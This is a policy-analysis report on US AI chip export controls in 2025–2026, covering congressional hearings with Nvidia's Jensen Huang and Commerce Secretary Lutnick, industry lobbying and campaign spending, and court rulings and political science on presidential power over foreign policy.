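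Huang was also the only witness at the Senate Banking hearing, which lasted nearly four hours. Warren said in her opening statement that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said that the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

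Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said. He added that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or turn over records, CBS News reported. But a person familiar with the matter told KIOS that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months earlier, and did not view the company as a target. In May 2025, the Commerce Department had also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records.

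Both accounts can be true if investigators dealt with Nvidia's lawyers but never with Huang. That would mean that by December 2026, more than two years after Commerce opened its inquiry, they had not questioned the chief executive of the company at the center of the case.

Huang said chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands inside computers, but he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send them there. He did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any. Senators could not check these claims against the government's evidence because no official testified.

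#### When and how Lutnick would testify

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the official best placed to explain the decisions. Scott had invited him and Huang to testify on December 3, according to International Business Times. Hindustan Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify before Congress on Nvidia* gave December 10 for a hearing with both men, but the Senate committee's notice listed only Huang, on December 3. Lutnick had most likely moved to a separate session on December 10. Lotz (2026) supports this in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors*, which reported that his new date of December 17 was a week later than planned.

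On December 1 Scott said Lutnick had agreed to testify and then backed out. He threatened a subpoena and also called BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify. Semafor reported that the White House had told Lutnick not to appear. The White House denied it, and about an hour after Scott's threat one of its officials said Lutnick would testify.

On December 2 the committee announced that it would interview Lutnick privately under oath on December 17, with a transcript. Warren demanded an open hearing, and Republican Senator Thom Tillis said that Lutnick should resign if he could not answer questions "publicly and under oath", according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick to testify under oath in Senate probe into Nvidia controversy*. Later that day Lutnick wrote that he had nothing to hide and would come to a public hearing.

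After questioning Huang on December 3, the committee authorized a subpoena by voice vote that will take effect if Lutnick fails to appear as promised, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*. As of December 4, a public hearing was planned for December 17, although some reports still described a private one.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had also asked Kessler to testify on December 3, but the date was still unconfirmed two days before, according to International Business Times' *'Potentially Telling'*.

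A subpoena puts political pressure on a cabinet secretary, but it is hard to enforce. If Lutnick refused to comply, the Senate could refer him for criminal contempt, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas generally does not cover executive officials acting in their official capacity.

Tillis could also put pressure on the Commerce Department through its nominees. He said that Lutnick's hesitation had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's objection to quick approval of a nominee. It doesn't defeat the nominee, but the Senate has to spend scarce time on the appointment, so even one senator can make it harder for a department to fill its posts.

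### What the Democratic majorities can do from January 2027

From January 3, 2027, Democrats will chair every committee in both chambers. They will be able to issue subpoenas and decide which hearings to hold without Republican votes. They will also be able to demand license data and publish it, as Mast did, if they find that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Schumer has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership.

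They have not settled who will lead this work. Lau and colleagues report that in October Jeffries did not rule out a special House committee on AI, but that some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority.

The Senate majority can also reject Trump's nominees, including any future commerce secretary or head of BIS, so it can demand commitments on export controls before a vote. But it cannot choose the nominee, and an acting official may be able to fill the post for months.

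Passing a law is harder. Democrats alone can pass a bill in the House, but they would need four Republicans in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The bill would then need Trump's signature, or the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override his veto. The 369 votes for the Remote Access Security Act suggest that a popular chip bill could reach two-thirds. But Republicans did not have to defy Trump in that vote, and some might change sides after a veto.

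The budget gives Democrats more power because the government needs new funding every year. They could refuse to fund BIS unless the funding law bars it from spending the money on licenses for a particular chip sale. Trump would still have to sign that law, but refusing would risk shutting down part of the government. Democrats would share the blame for a shutdown, and BIS staff might have to stop some of the enforcement work that Democrats want to expand.

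None of these powers lets Congress put a company on the Entity List by a committee vote or cancel a license. Its only part in the voluntary reviews of frontier models is to ask about them. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would change the rules for developers. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would require developers to report more safety incidents, undergo audits and follow new disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to do much of the work of building their successors. The bill would override only state AI laws that are less strict.

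Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. A version that only Democrats support could pass the House in 2027 but would stall in the Senate. Members who want a joint approach can also work through the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which was founded by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran and has more than two dozen members. The caucus has no formal powers, but it plans to help write bills and to gather information from industry and the intelligence agencies when an AI system fails.

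## Industry lobbying and access to the president

Companies try to influence AI policy through registered lobbying, campaign money, and direct access to the president and his staff. They have to report their lobbying and campaign money publicly, but no law requires a chief executive to disclose what he said to the president. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren accused "Mr. Huang and his friends in the Trump administration" of putting money ahead of national security, according to Hendrix's transcript.

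### Registered lobbying

Companies with federal lobbyists must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which parts of the government they contacted. The table gives their spending in millions of dollars. Most of the 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, and Anthropic's comes from Quartz (2026). The 2026 figures combine first-quarter totals from Tech Oversight with second-quarter totals from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One and Tech Oversight campaign against the industry's influence, but they took the numbers from federal filings.

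| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | about 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | about 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives somewhat lower 2025 totals for Alphabet and Microsoft. It puts Amazon's total at $17.9 million and reports that AMD also raised its lobbying budget.

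Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and nearly eight times as much in 2025. The 2025 total was still less than 0.1% of the $5.5 billion the company expected to lose from the H20 restrictions.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Gold (2026) reported $5.9 million for Meta in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

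*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, although the figures above add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, but those would not change the sum of three reported numbers. POGO may have included the reports of outside lobbying firms, which file separately. One such firm, BGR Government Affairs, reported $120,000 for its work for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025.

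#### What Nvidia disclosed

In its lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed as subjects the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the next defense act and changes to the EAR. It lobbied the offices that set policy on these subjects: both chambers of Congress, Commerce, Treasury, the NSC and two other White House offices. It did not list State, Defense or Energy under trade, although those departments review license applications alongside Commerce.

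Four of the five lobbyists Nvidia named had worked in government. One was legislative director for Michael McCaul until October 2023, while McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and pressed BIS to cut off Huawei. Another worked for the U.S. trade representative and the White House in Trump's first term, and a third was an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden. These lobbyists gave Nvidia contacts in both parties.

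The filings don't give meeting dates, officials' names or the company's position on a bill. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that naming a bill does not reveal which of its provisions a company supports. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on OVERWATCH, for example, but they disagree about chip controls. The article also says that lobbying spending does not prove that a company changed a decision.

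### Campaign money

Companies can't give money directly to candidates for federal office. Their employees can contribute to a company political action committee (PAC), which gives limited sums to candidates. Companies and rich donors can also give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which must spend the money independently of the candidates they support.

Nvidia registered an employee PAC in August 2026. Employees can give it up to $5,000 a year, and it will donate to candidates of both parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. Anthropic set up its own PAC earlier that year.

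Much larger sums went to super PACs and similar groups. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Tech Oversight put the industry's super PAC money at $190 million by April.

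Some executives gave money to support Trump and his party more generally. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the president's super PAC. Elon Musk gave about $90.6 million in the 2026 elections, more than half of it to his own America PAC, which mostly supports Republicans.

The Democrats won both chambers anyway. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. A donor can still gain from supporting the losing side, because a president may remember who helped his party. Campaign money would then be more useful for gaining access to the president than for winning the election.

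### What companies and their critics want

Chip makers want to sell to as many countries as possible. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to have the chip provisions taken out of the defense bill, according to a Politico report cited in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The companies argue that broad restrictions would speed up China's work on its own chips.

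*Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) gave the Senate three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, open models should remain available, and "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first". Nvidia nevertheless lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have written the last principle into law. Huang seems to support giving America priority as long as Nvidia decides how to do it.

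The large cloud companies want to build data centers abroad, so Microsoft opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. But they also compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Amazon supported it too.

Model developers disagree with one another. Anthropic has long supported tight chip controls, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. OpenAI belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that opposes the chip bills. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying covered tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Without that protection, developers that agreed to withhold a dangerous model might be sued for restricting competition.

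In a letter dated September 3, 2026, the council and other industry groups asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense act, according to Roll Call. They argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over the industry's products was harmful. They also opposed the MATCH Act, as did the Dutch government on behalf of ASML, which makes chip-making machines. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, though some members may not object to every provision. Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign against the bills.

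The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asks Congress to extend through 2035 the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. This request matters for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. By October, the law's expiration date had moved from September to December 2026. Many of the letter's other requests have little to do with AI, such as dropping proposed limits on stock buybacks by defense contractors.

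Groups that want tighter rules also lobby, usually with less money. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic spends about as much on lobbying as Nvidia and gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. But Leading the Future alone had raised more than six times that amount.

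### Huang's meetings with Trump

In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. On April 9, NPR reported that after the dinner the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip in China.

Later meetings came shortly before decisions that Nvidia wanted. Huang saw Trump in July, days before Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licenses, and again on August 6, two days before Commerce reportedly began issuing them.

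On December 3, 2025, Huang discussed export controls with Trump at the White House and spoke with senators. Five days later Trump announced the H200 sales, which Lau and colleagues say followed months of lobbying by Huang. During the same visit to Washington, Huang urged Congress not to let states regulate AI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. Trump signed an order against state AI laws soon afterward.

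Huang's access let him skip the usual license process and make his case directly to the president. But others had access too, and Trump did not allow the Blackwell sales that Marco Rubio and other advisers reportedly opposed.

Huang also has a formal role as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen. The council can only advise, but in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force asked it to study the risks of AI. Several council members run or invest in companies that new rules on those risks would affect.

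Warren objected to such access before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. She said Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" and wanted Congress to set export policy by law. Huang and Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, attended the state dinner for Xi, but their attendance does not show that they took part in negotiations.

### Huang's resignation and reinstatement

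On October 29, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on November 8, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. He resigned as chief executive and as a director on November 12, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia's market value fell by about $1 trillion over the following days.

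Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over the company. In mid-November, chairman Harvey Jones said the board did not intend to reappoint Huang and wanted to find a permanent successor soon, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia překonala očekávání a zvýšila výhled*. But Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take Huang back, and by November 23 the board had reinstated him.

A president has no legal power to choose the head of a private company, whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. But Trump had power over Nvidia's business because his administration decides on its export licenses and tariffs. He would not have needed to mention either for the directors to think of them. The directors also had a commercial reason to bring Huang back, because the company's value had fallen so much. It is not publicly known which of these mattered most to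 them.

Five Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren, Maria Cantwell, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". The intervention could affect more than Huang's job. A chief executive who owes his position partly to the president may find it harder to oppose him, and officials may hesitate to investigate a company whose leader the president has publicly backed.

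Huang told the Senate in written testimony, "The U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." He did not mention his meetings with Trump or the president's part in his return. He also said that he had not believed the former Megaspeed executive was a spy, had never given her confidential information, and that the government had never briefed him about her.

Huang is right that the government has the legal authority to set export policy, but Nvidia lobbied on three bills and on the BIS rules in a single quarter, and he discussed those rules with the president. He admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. The company has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and created a board committee on national security and export controls.

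### Officials' financial interests

Issue One claims that David Sacks could profit from the AI policies he worked on in the White House. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to the group's reading of his filings. The White House had given Sacks ethics waivers, which allow officials to work on matters that affect their remaining investments. His spokeswoman denied a conflict of interest and said his government service had cost him money.

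Counting Sacks's investments exaggerates his conflict of interest, because many companies use AI and most would gain little from any one decision. The waivers don't settle whether the conflict was serious, because the White House was approving the conduct of its own adviser. His public positions are mixed evidence. He opposed long reviews of new models, as an investor might, but defended the order that took two Anthropic products offline.

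House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as commerce secretary. Lutnick says he has nothing to hide. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars an official from working on a matter that would affect his own finances or those of his spouse or minor children, but it does not treat an adult child's investments the same way. Investigators therefore need to establish who owned the shares, what Lutnick knew about them, and whether he decided in Nvidia's favor.

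The conflict-of-interest law does not cover the president. If a donor gives money to Trump's super PAC and later gets a favorable decision, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the donation was made in exchange for the decision.

### What industry won and lost

| Decision | What companies sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft opposed it | BIS stopped enforcement |
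| H20 sales to China, 2025 | Nvidia wanted no license requirement | Requirement in April, promise of licenses in July |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Nvidia opposed it; Microsoft supported it | Negotiators dropped it |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | Nvidia wanted permission | Permission, with a 25% charge |
| Review of new models, June 2026 | Some companies wanted at most 14 days | At most 30 days, down from 90 |
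| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic wanted to keep them available | Offline, then back by July 1 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip sellers wanted to supply foreign data centers | New license requirements |

Nvidia did better in this period than its lobbying spending would suggest. Meta spent five times as much as Nvidia in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the first half of 2026 but still had two models taken offline. Direct access to the president seems to have helped Nvidia more than its lobbying budget did, though access did not always help, as with the April 2025 dinner.

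Companies in the industry also did not always want the same thing, so a count of industry's wins depends on which company is being considered. Congress's decision to drop the GAIN AI Act was a win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft. Anthropic would have preferred stricter controls on the chips that Nvidia fought to sell.

#### Why a favorable decision does not prove influence

Officials may give a company what it lobbied for because they already agreed with it. Trump had promised less regulation of AI before most of these decisions, and his advisers had their own arguments for selling older chips to China. Companies also lobby hardest when a decision is near, so a meeting shortly before an announcement may be a result of the coming decision rather than its cause.

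The timing of a meeting is better evidence of influence if officials change course right afterward and nothing else can explain the change. The administration's bargaining with China over rare earth magnets could also explain the July 2025 change. In December 2025 Huang's meeting came five days before the H200 announcement, but officials had debated such sales for months, so he may have affected the final terms more than the basic decision.

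Documents can provide stronger evidence, particularly drafts that show who changed a text and when. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, copied by Quiver Quantitative, confirms that the company lobbied on the defense act while Congress was negotiating it. The filing does not show whether negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act because of Nvidia, because of the White House, or because they doubted that it would work. Emails between Nvidia, the White House and the negotiators could show the reason.

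Accounts by participants can be the strongest evidence, especially when given under oath or by someone with no reason to exaggerate a company's role. Trump's statement that Huang talked him down from 20% to 15% is the clearest example, because Trump made the decision himself and described a specific change. It proves that Huang affected the price of the H20 licenses, but not that he was the reason Trump allowed the sales.

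The Megaspeed case is less clear. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Although that sequence looks suspicious, a criminal investigation is usually a greater threat to a company than a Commerce inquiry. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to testify on December 17, when he could say what Nvidia asked for and who decided to hand over the case.

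## How far the president dominates: political science and the courts

Executive primacy is the claim that the president and the agencies, not Congress, decide national security policy in practice. This claim is so loose that it fits almost any evidence, because presidents always make many decisions and members of Congress always object to some of them. A testable version is that when the president and a majority of Congress want different things on AI chips, model weights or model releases, the government does what the president wants.

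A law that Congress enacted over the president's objection would count against this version. So would the president giving up a decision he wanted to keep because Congress was about to pass a bill, or a court ending a measure that he could not restore by other means. If a department continued a policy after the president told it to stop, that would count against his control of his own officials, but it would not mean that Congress controlled them.

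### Counting votes, budgets and agencies

In *The Two Presidencies*, Wildavsky (1966) argued that the United States has one presidency for domestic affairs and a stronger one for defense and foreign policy. He thought that presidents could almost always get support for a foreign policy they believed would protect the nation, and that finding one that worked was harder. His main evidence was that Congress enacted 65% of presidents' foreign policy proposals from 1948 to 1964, compared with 40% of their domestic proposals.

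Many researchers repeated the test with later votes in Congress, and most found little or no difference. Wildavsky himself eventually concluded that his result held only for the 1950s, when Americans largely agreed on foreign policy.

But congressional votes may be the wrong way to measure a president's dominance, because presidents choose which votes to take a public position on and can raise their success rate by staying out of fights they expect to lose. *Foreign Policy Votes and Presidential Support in Congress* (Mack, DeRouen and Lanoue, 2011) quotes a political scientist who attributed President Obama's record success rate largely to this practice.

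Congress also votes on less foreign policy than it used to. It passed 162 foreign policy laws in 1947 and 1948 but only 44 in 1995 and 1996, according to data cited by Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis in *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* (2008). If Congress leaves the largest decisions to the president, its remaining votes can't measure his power over those decisions.

The three researchers therefore looked at two other kinds of evidence. One was the yearly budget, which Congress cannot easily hand over to the president. They compared what presidents requested for each agency with what Congress provided, using 607 yearly observations from fiscal 1969 to 2000, and scored each one as:

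$$\text{success} = -\left|\,\%\Delta\text{ requested} - \%\Delta\text{ enacted}\,\right|$$

If a president asked for 10% more than the year before and Congress provided 4% more, the score was −6 percentage points. A score of zero meant the president got exactly what he asked for. Presidents scored about 8 points better on foreign and defense agencies than on domestic ones, roughly the same advantage they gained when their party controlled both chambers.

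The other evidence was the design of 407 agencies created between 1946 and 2000. A president has more control over an agency if it has a single head, if he can dismiss that head at any time, if he need not balance appointments between the parties, and if the agency belongs to a cabinet department or the Executive Office of the President. Foreign policy agencies were 27 percentage points more likely than domestic ones to have all four features, after the researchers allowed for other differences.

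BIS has all four, as did more than half of the agencies in the study, so its structure gets the highest possible score for presidential control on this measure. The budget result is harder to apply to BIS, because the study presumably counts the Commerce Department as domestic. But Congress sets the bureau's budget, so it decides how many people can enforce a control, even if it had no part in writing that control.

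#### Why Congress gives way

Canes-Wrone and colleagues give three reasons for the president's advantage: he can act first, he has better information, and voters judge presidents on foreign policy but judge members of Congress mostly on domestic issues. The first two fit AI policy well, since BIS can put a rule into force the day it publishes it and the NSA keeps the threshold for testing models classified. The third may be changing for AI, which influenced many voters in the 2026 midterm elections.

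Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, gave a similar explanation in *Why the President (Almost) Always Wins in Foreign Affairs* (1988), arguing that presidents usually win because the executive acts first, Congress goes along and the courts decline to interfere. He studied the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted such aid.

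According to Taylor's *Who Leads on Foreign Policy*, Koh accepted in his 1990 book on the subject that the president must play the main part, because 535 members of Congress cannot act quickly or keep secrets. But Koh warned that presidents who act alone win in the short run and often lose later, when a policy fails. Taylor adds that Congress tends to wait for a disaster or scandal before investigating. The hearings of December 2026 followed this pattern. Congress had received figures on the H200 licenses months earlier, but its most intense questioning began only after the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed.

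#### Control depends on the policy tool

*Sailing the Water's Edge* (2015), by Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley, examines which foreign policy tools presidents control, rather than treating foreign policy as a single subject. They told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs that presidents have much less control where material interests and ideological divisions are important. Milner told Princeton Alumni Weekly that presidents are more constrained in using economic tools, such as tariffs and trade agreements, than in using military force.

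The evidence in Milner and Tingley's *Sailing the Water's Edge* includes data on lobbying, votes, the structure of agencies and public opinion, and a case study of American policy in Africa, according to Hankla's review of the book. Their 2012 presentation of early results, which has the same title, used 223 House votes and 208 Senate votes. They found that a president's support moved members of his own party more on military aid and deployments than on trade, immigration or development aid. They also reran the 2008 study and found that that study's results held only for security budgets and agencies.

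The two scholars acknowledged that their vote analysis measures a president's effect only on his own party, and that presidents may take positions when they expect members to follow. When the scholars counted only whether the president won or lost, the difference between security and other foreign policy votes disappeared.

Milner and Tingley's list of policy areas has no category for export controls. BIS justifies chip controls on national security grounds, often with secret evidence, but the controls also cost some companies billions of dollars and help others. Their theory would therefore predict that Congress takes more interest in chip sales than in classified model tests, where fewer companies have money at stake and outsiders know less. By December 2026 Congress had several developed bills on chips and had barely begun on model releases. None of the chip bills had become law, however,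 so Congress's interest had not given it control.

All this research predates the AI chip controls, so it can suggest what to look for in them but cannot show who decided them.

### What the courts allow

*United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) concerned arms exports. In 1934 Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, and prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given away too much of its power. The Supreme Court disagreed and said Congress could give the president wide discretion in foreign affairs. It also called the president the "sole organ" of the government in international relations, a phrase government lawyers have quoted ever since to defend presidents who acted without Congress.

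*Curtiss-Wright* supports presidential action under ECRA more strongly than it supports a president acting without Congress's authorization, because Roosevelt was using a power that Congress had given him. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as giving presidents unlimited power in foreign affairs.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) set the main limit on presidential power. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion gave the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will.

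Under this test, most chip controls have the strongest support, because ECRA authorizes them. A president who required licenses for model releases without a statute authorizing it would be in the uncertain middle category at best. The 15% share of H20 revenue was in the weakest position, because ECRA forbids charging for a license. If Congress enacts the AI OVERWATCH Act, a president who issued a license that it forbids would also be in the weakest position.

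#### The tariff ruling of February 2026

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit and put tariffs on imports from almost every country, citing his power under the act to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act lists nine kinds of action against foreign trade and property, none of which raises revenue. The power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading it to include tariffs would make the act partly unconstitutional.

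The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for a power of extraordinary importance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the act's words was enough. The dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the act did authorize tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

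Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone in peacetime, but left open how the doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that none of the justices treated foreign affairs as an independent source of presidential power. Even the dissent relied on the statute's wording to defend the tariffs.

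The ruling has little effect on ordinary chip licensing, because ECRA clearly lets the government restrict exports and a license requirement is not a tax. ECRA also lets the president act without first declaring an emergency, which IEEPA requires.

The power to forbid chip sales may not include the power to charge for them. Government lawyers might have argued that if officials may forbid H20 sales completely, they may also take the milder step of allowing them for 15% of the revenue. The Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in the tariff case, where the government argued that the power to prohibit imports implied a lesser power to tax them. The 25% tariff on the H200 is legally safer because it rests on section 232, which refers to duties and which the justices distinguished from IEEPA. The ruling does not settle the objection that this tariff is really a tax on exports.

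The November 2026 rule on remote access is harder to assess, because BIS claimed power over rented chips under ECRA, which does not mention them. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett were suspicious when a president claimed a sweeping new power under an old law, and ECRA was eight years old when BIS issued this rule. But regulating rentals costs far less than worldwide tariffs, and restricting foreign access to technology is much closer to what Congress intended in 2018. Kagan's group would probably ask whether a rental fits the ordinary meaning of an export or transfer. A challenger could lose before a court considers either question, because ECRA bars the usual lawsuit against BIS.

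If a challenger won, the president might impose the same limits under IEEPA. After the tariff ruling, he can still block or prohibit foreign transactions once he declares an emergency. But IEEPA exempts information and informational materials, and federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to stop restrictions on TikTok. A developer would have a fair argument that the exemption covers a model's answers.

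#### How often courts stop a president

Lawsuits over foreign policy have usually failed. R Street Institute's *Congress and Foreign Affairs* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Anthony Marcum, who explains that courts are unwilling to second-guess military decisions and have created their own barriers to such cases. The tariff ruling and the decisions against the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic are large exceptions.

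In those cases, small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. But the companies most affected by the 15% charge and the June export order chose not to sue.

Courts are also slow. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year while judges heard the challenges to them. The order against Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, ending long before a court could have ruled on it. A president can therefore achieve much of what he wants with a measure that the courts would eventually strike down.

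### Ten decisions, 2022 to 2026

The last column gives the position on December 4, 2026.

| Decision | Who started it | Who opposed it | Who signed or issued it | Did Congress vote on it? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | White House officials | Some chip companies | BIS | No | In force, with changes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Biden officials | Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, European Commission | BIS | No | Four months, never enforced |
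| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | Administration, after a request from House members | Nvidia | Private notice, signer not public | No | Three months until the promise of licenses |
| 15% of H20 revenue, August 2025 | Trump | Some former officials | No published agreement | No | Unclear, little money collected |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | BIS | China | BIS | No | Six weeks until its suspension |
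| H200 sales, December 2025 | Trump, after Nvidia's lobbying | Members of both parties | BIS; Trump signed the tariff | No | In force |
| Voluntary model reviews, June 2026 | White House | Sacks and some executives, in the draft | Trump | No | In force |
| Order against Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Commerce, after Amazon's warning | Anthropic | Lutnick | No | 18 days |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Treasury and NSC | Commerce, reportedly | BIS | No, but the House had passed a related bill | In force |
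| Megaspeed listing, November 2026 | Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative | Commerce, reportedly | BIS | No | In force |

Congress did not vote on any of the ten decisions, and no court ended any of them. The executive branch stopped enforcing, suspended or reversed four of them within four months. This supports the view that the executive branch dominates Congress, at least for the period when these decisions mattered most.

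The evidence that the president personally controlled policy is weaker. Trump announced or signed three of the eight decisions made in his second term, and gave up the affiliates rule in a trade deal. But for about a year, Commerce reportedly resisted officials who wanted to list Megaspeed. When the dispute became public, Trump said he would make a decision, which suggests he had not already made one. Officials can settle questions the president has not decided, but only until he takes an interest.

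The table also makes the executive look stronger by including only executive decisions. It omits the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025. The president wanted the bill to fail, and it did not become law. The table also omits the Blackwell chip sales that Trump considered but did not allow, a decision that opposition from his advisers and Congress may have influenced.

### Three rival explanations

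#### Cabinet rivalry

If cabinet rivalry decided policy, the outcome would depend on which officials won the argument and which department controlled the text. The two decisions of November 2026 fit this well, because other officials overcame resistance from Commerce in both. The 2022 rule also began outside BIS, though the head of BIS agreed with its direction.

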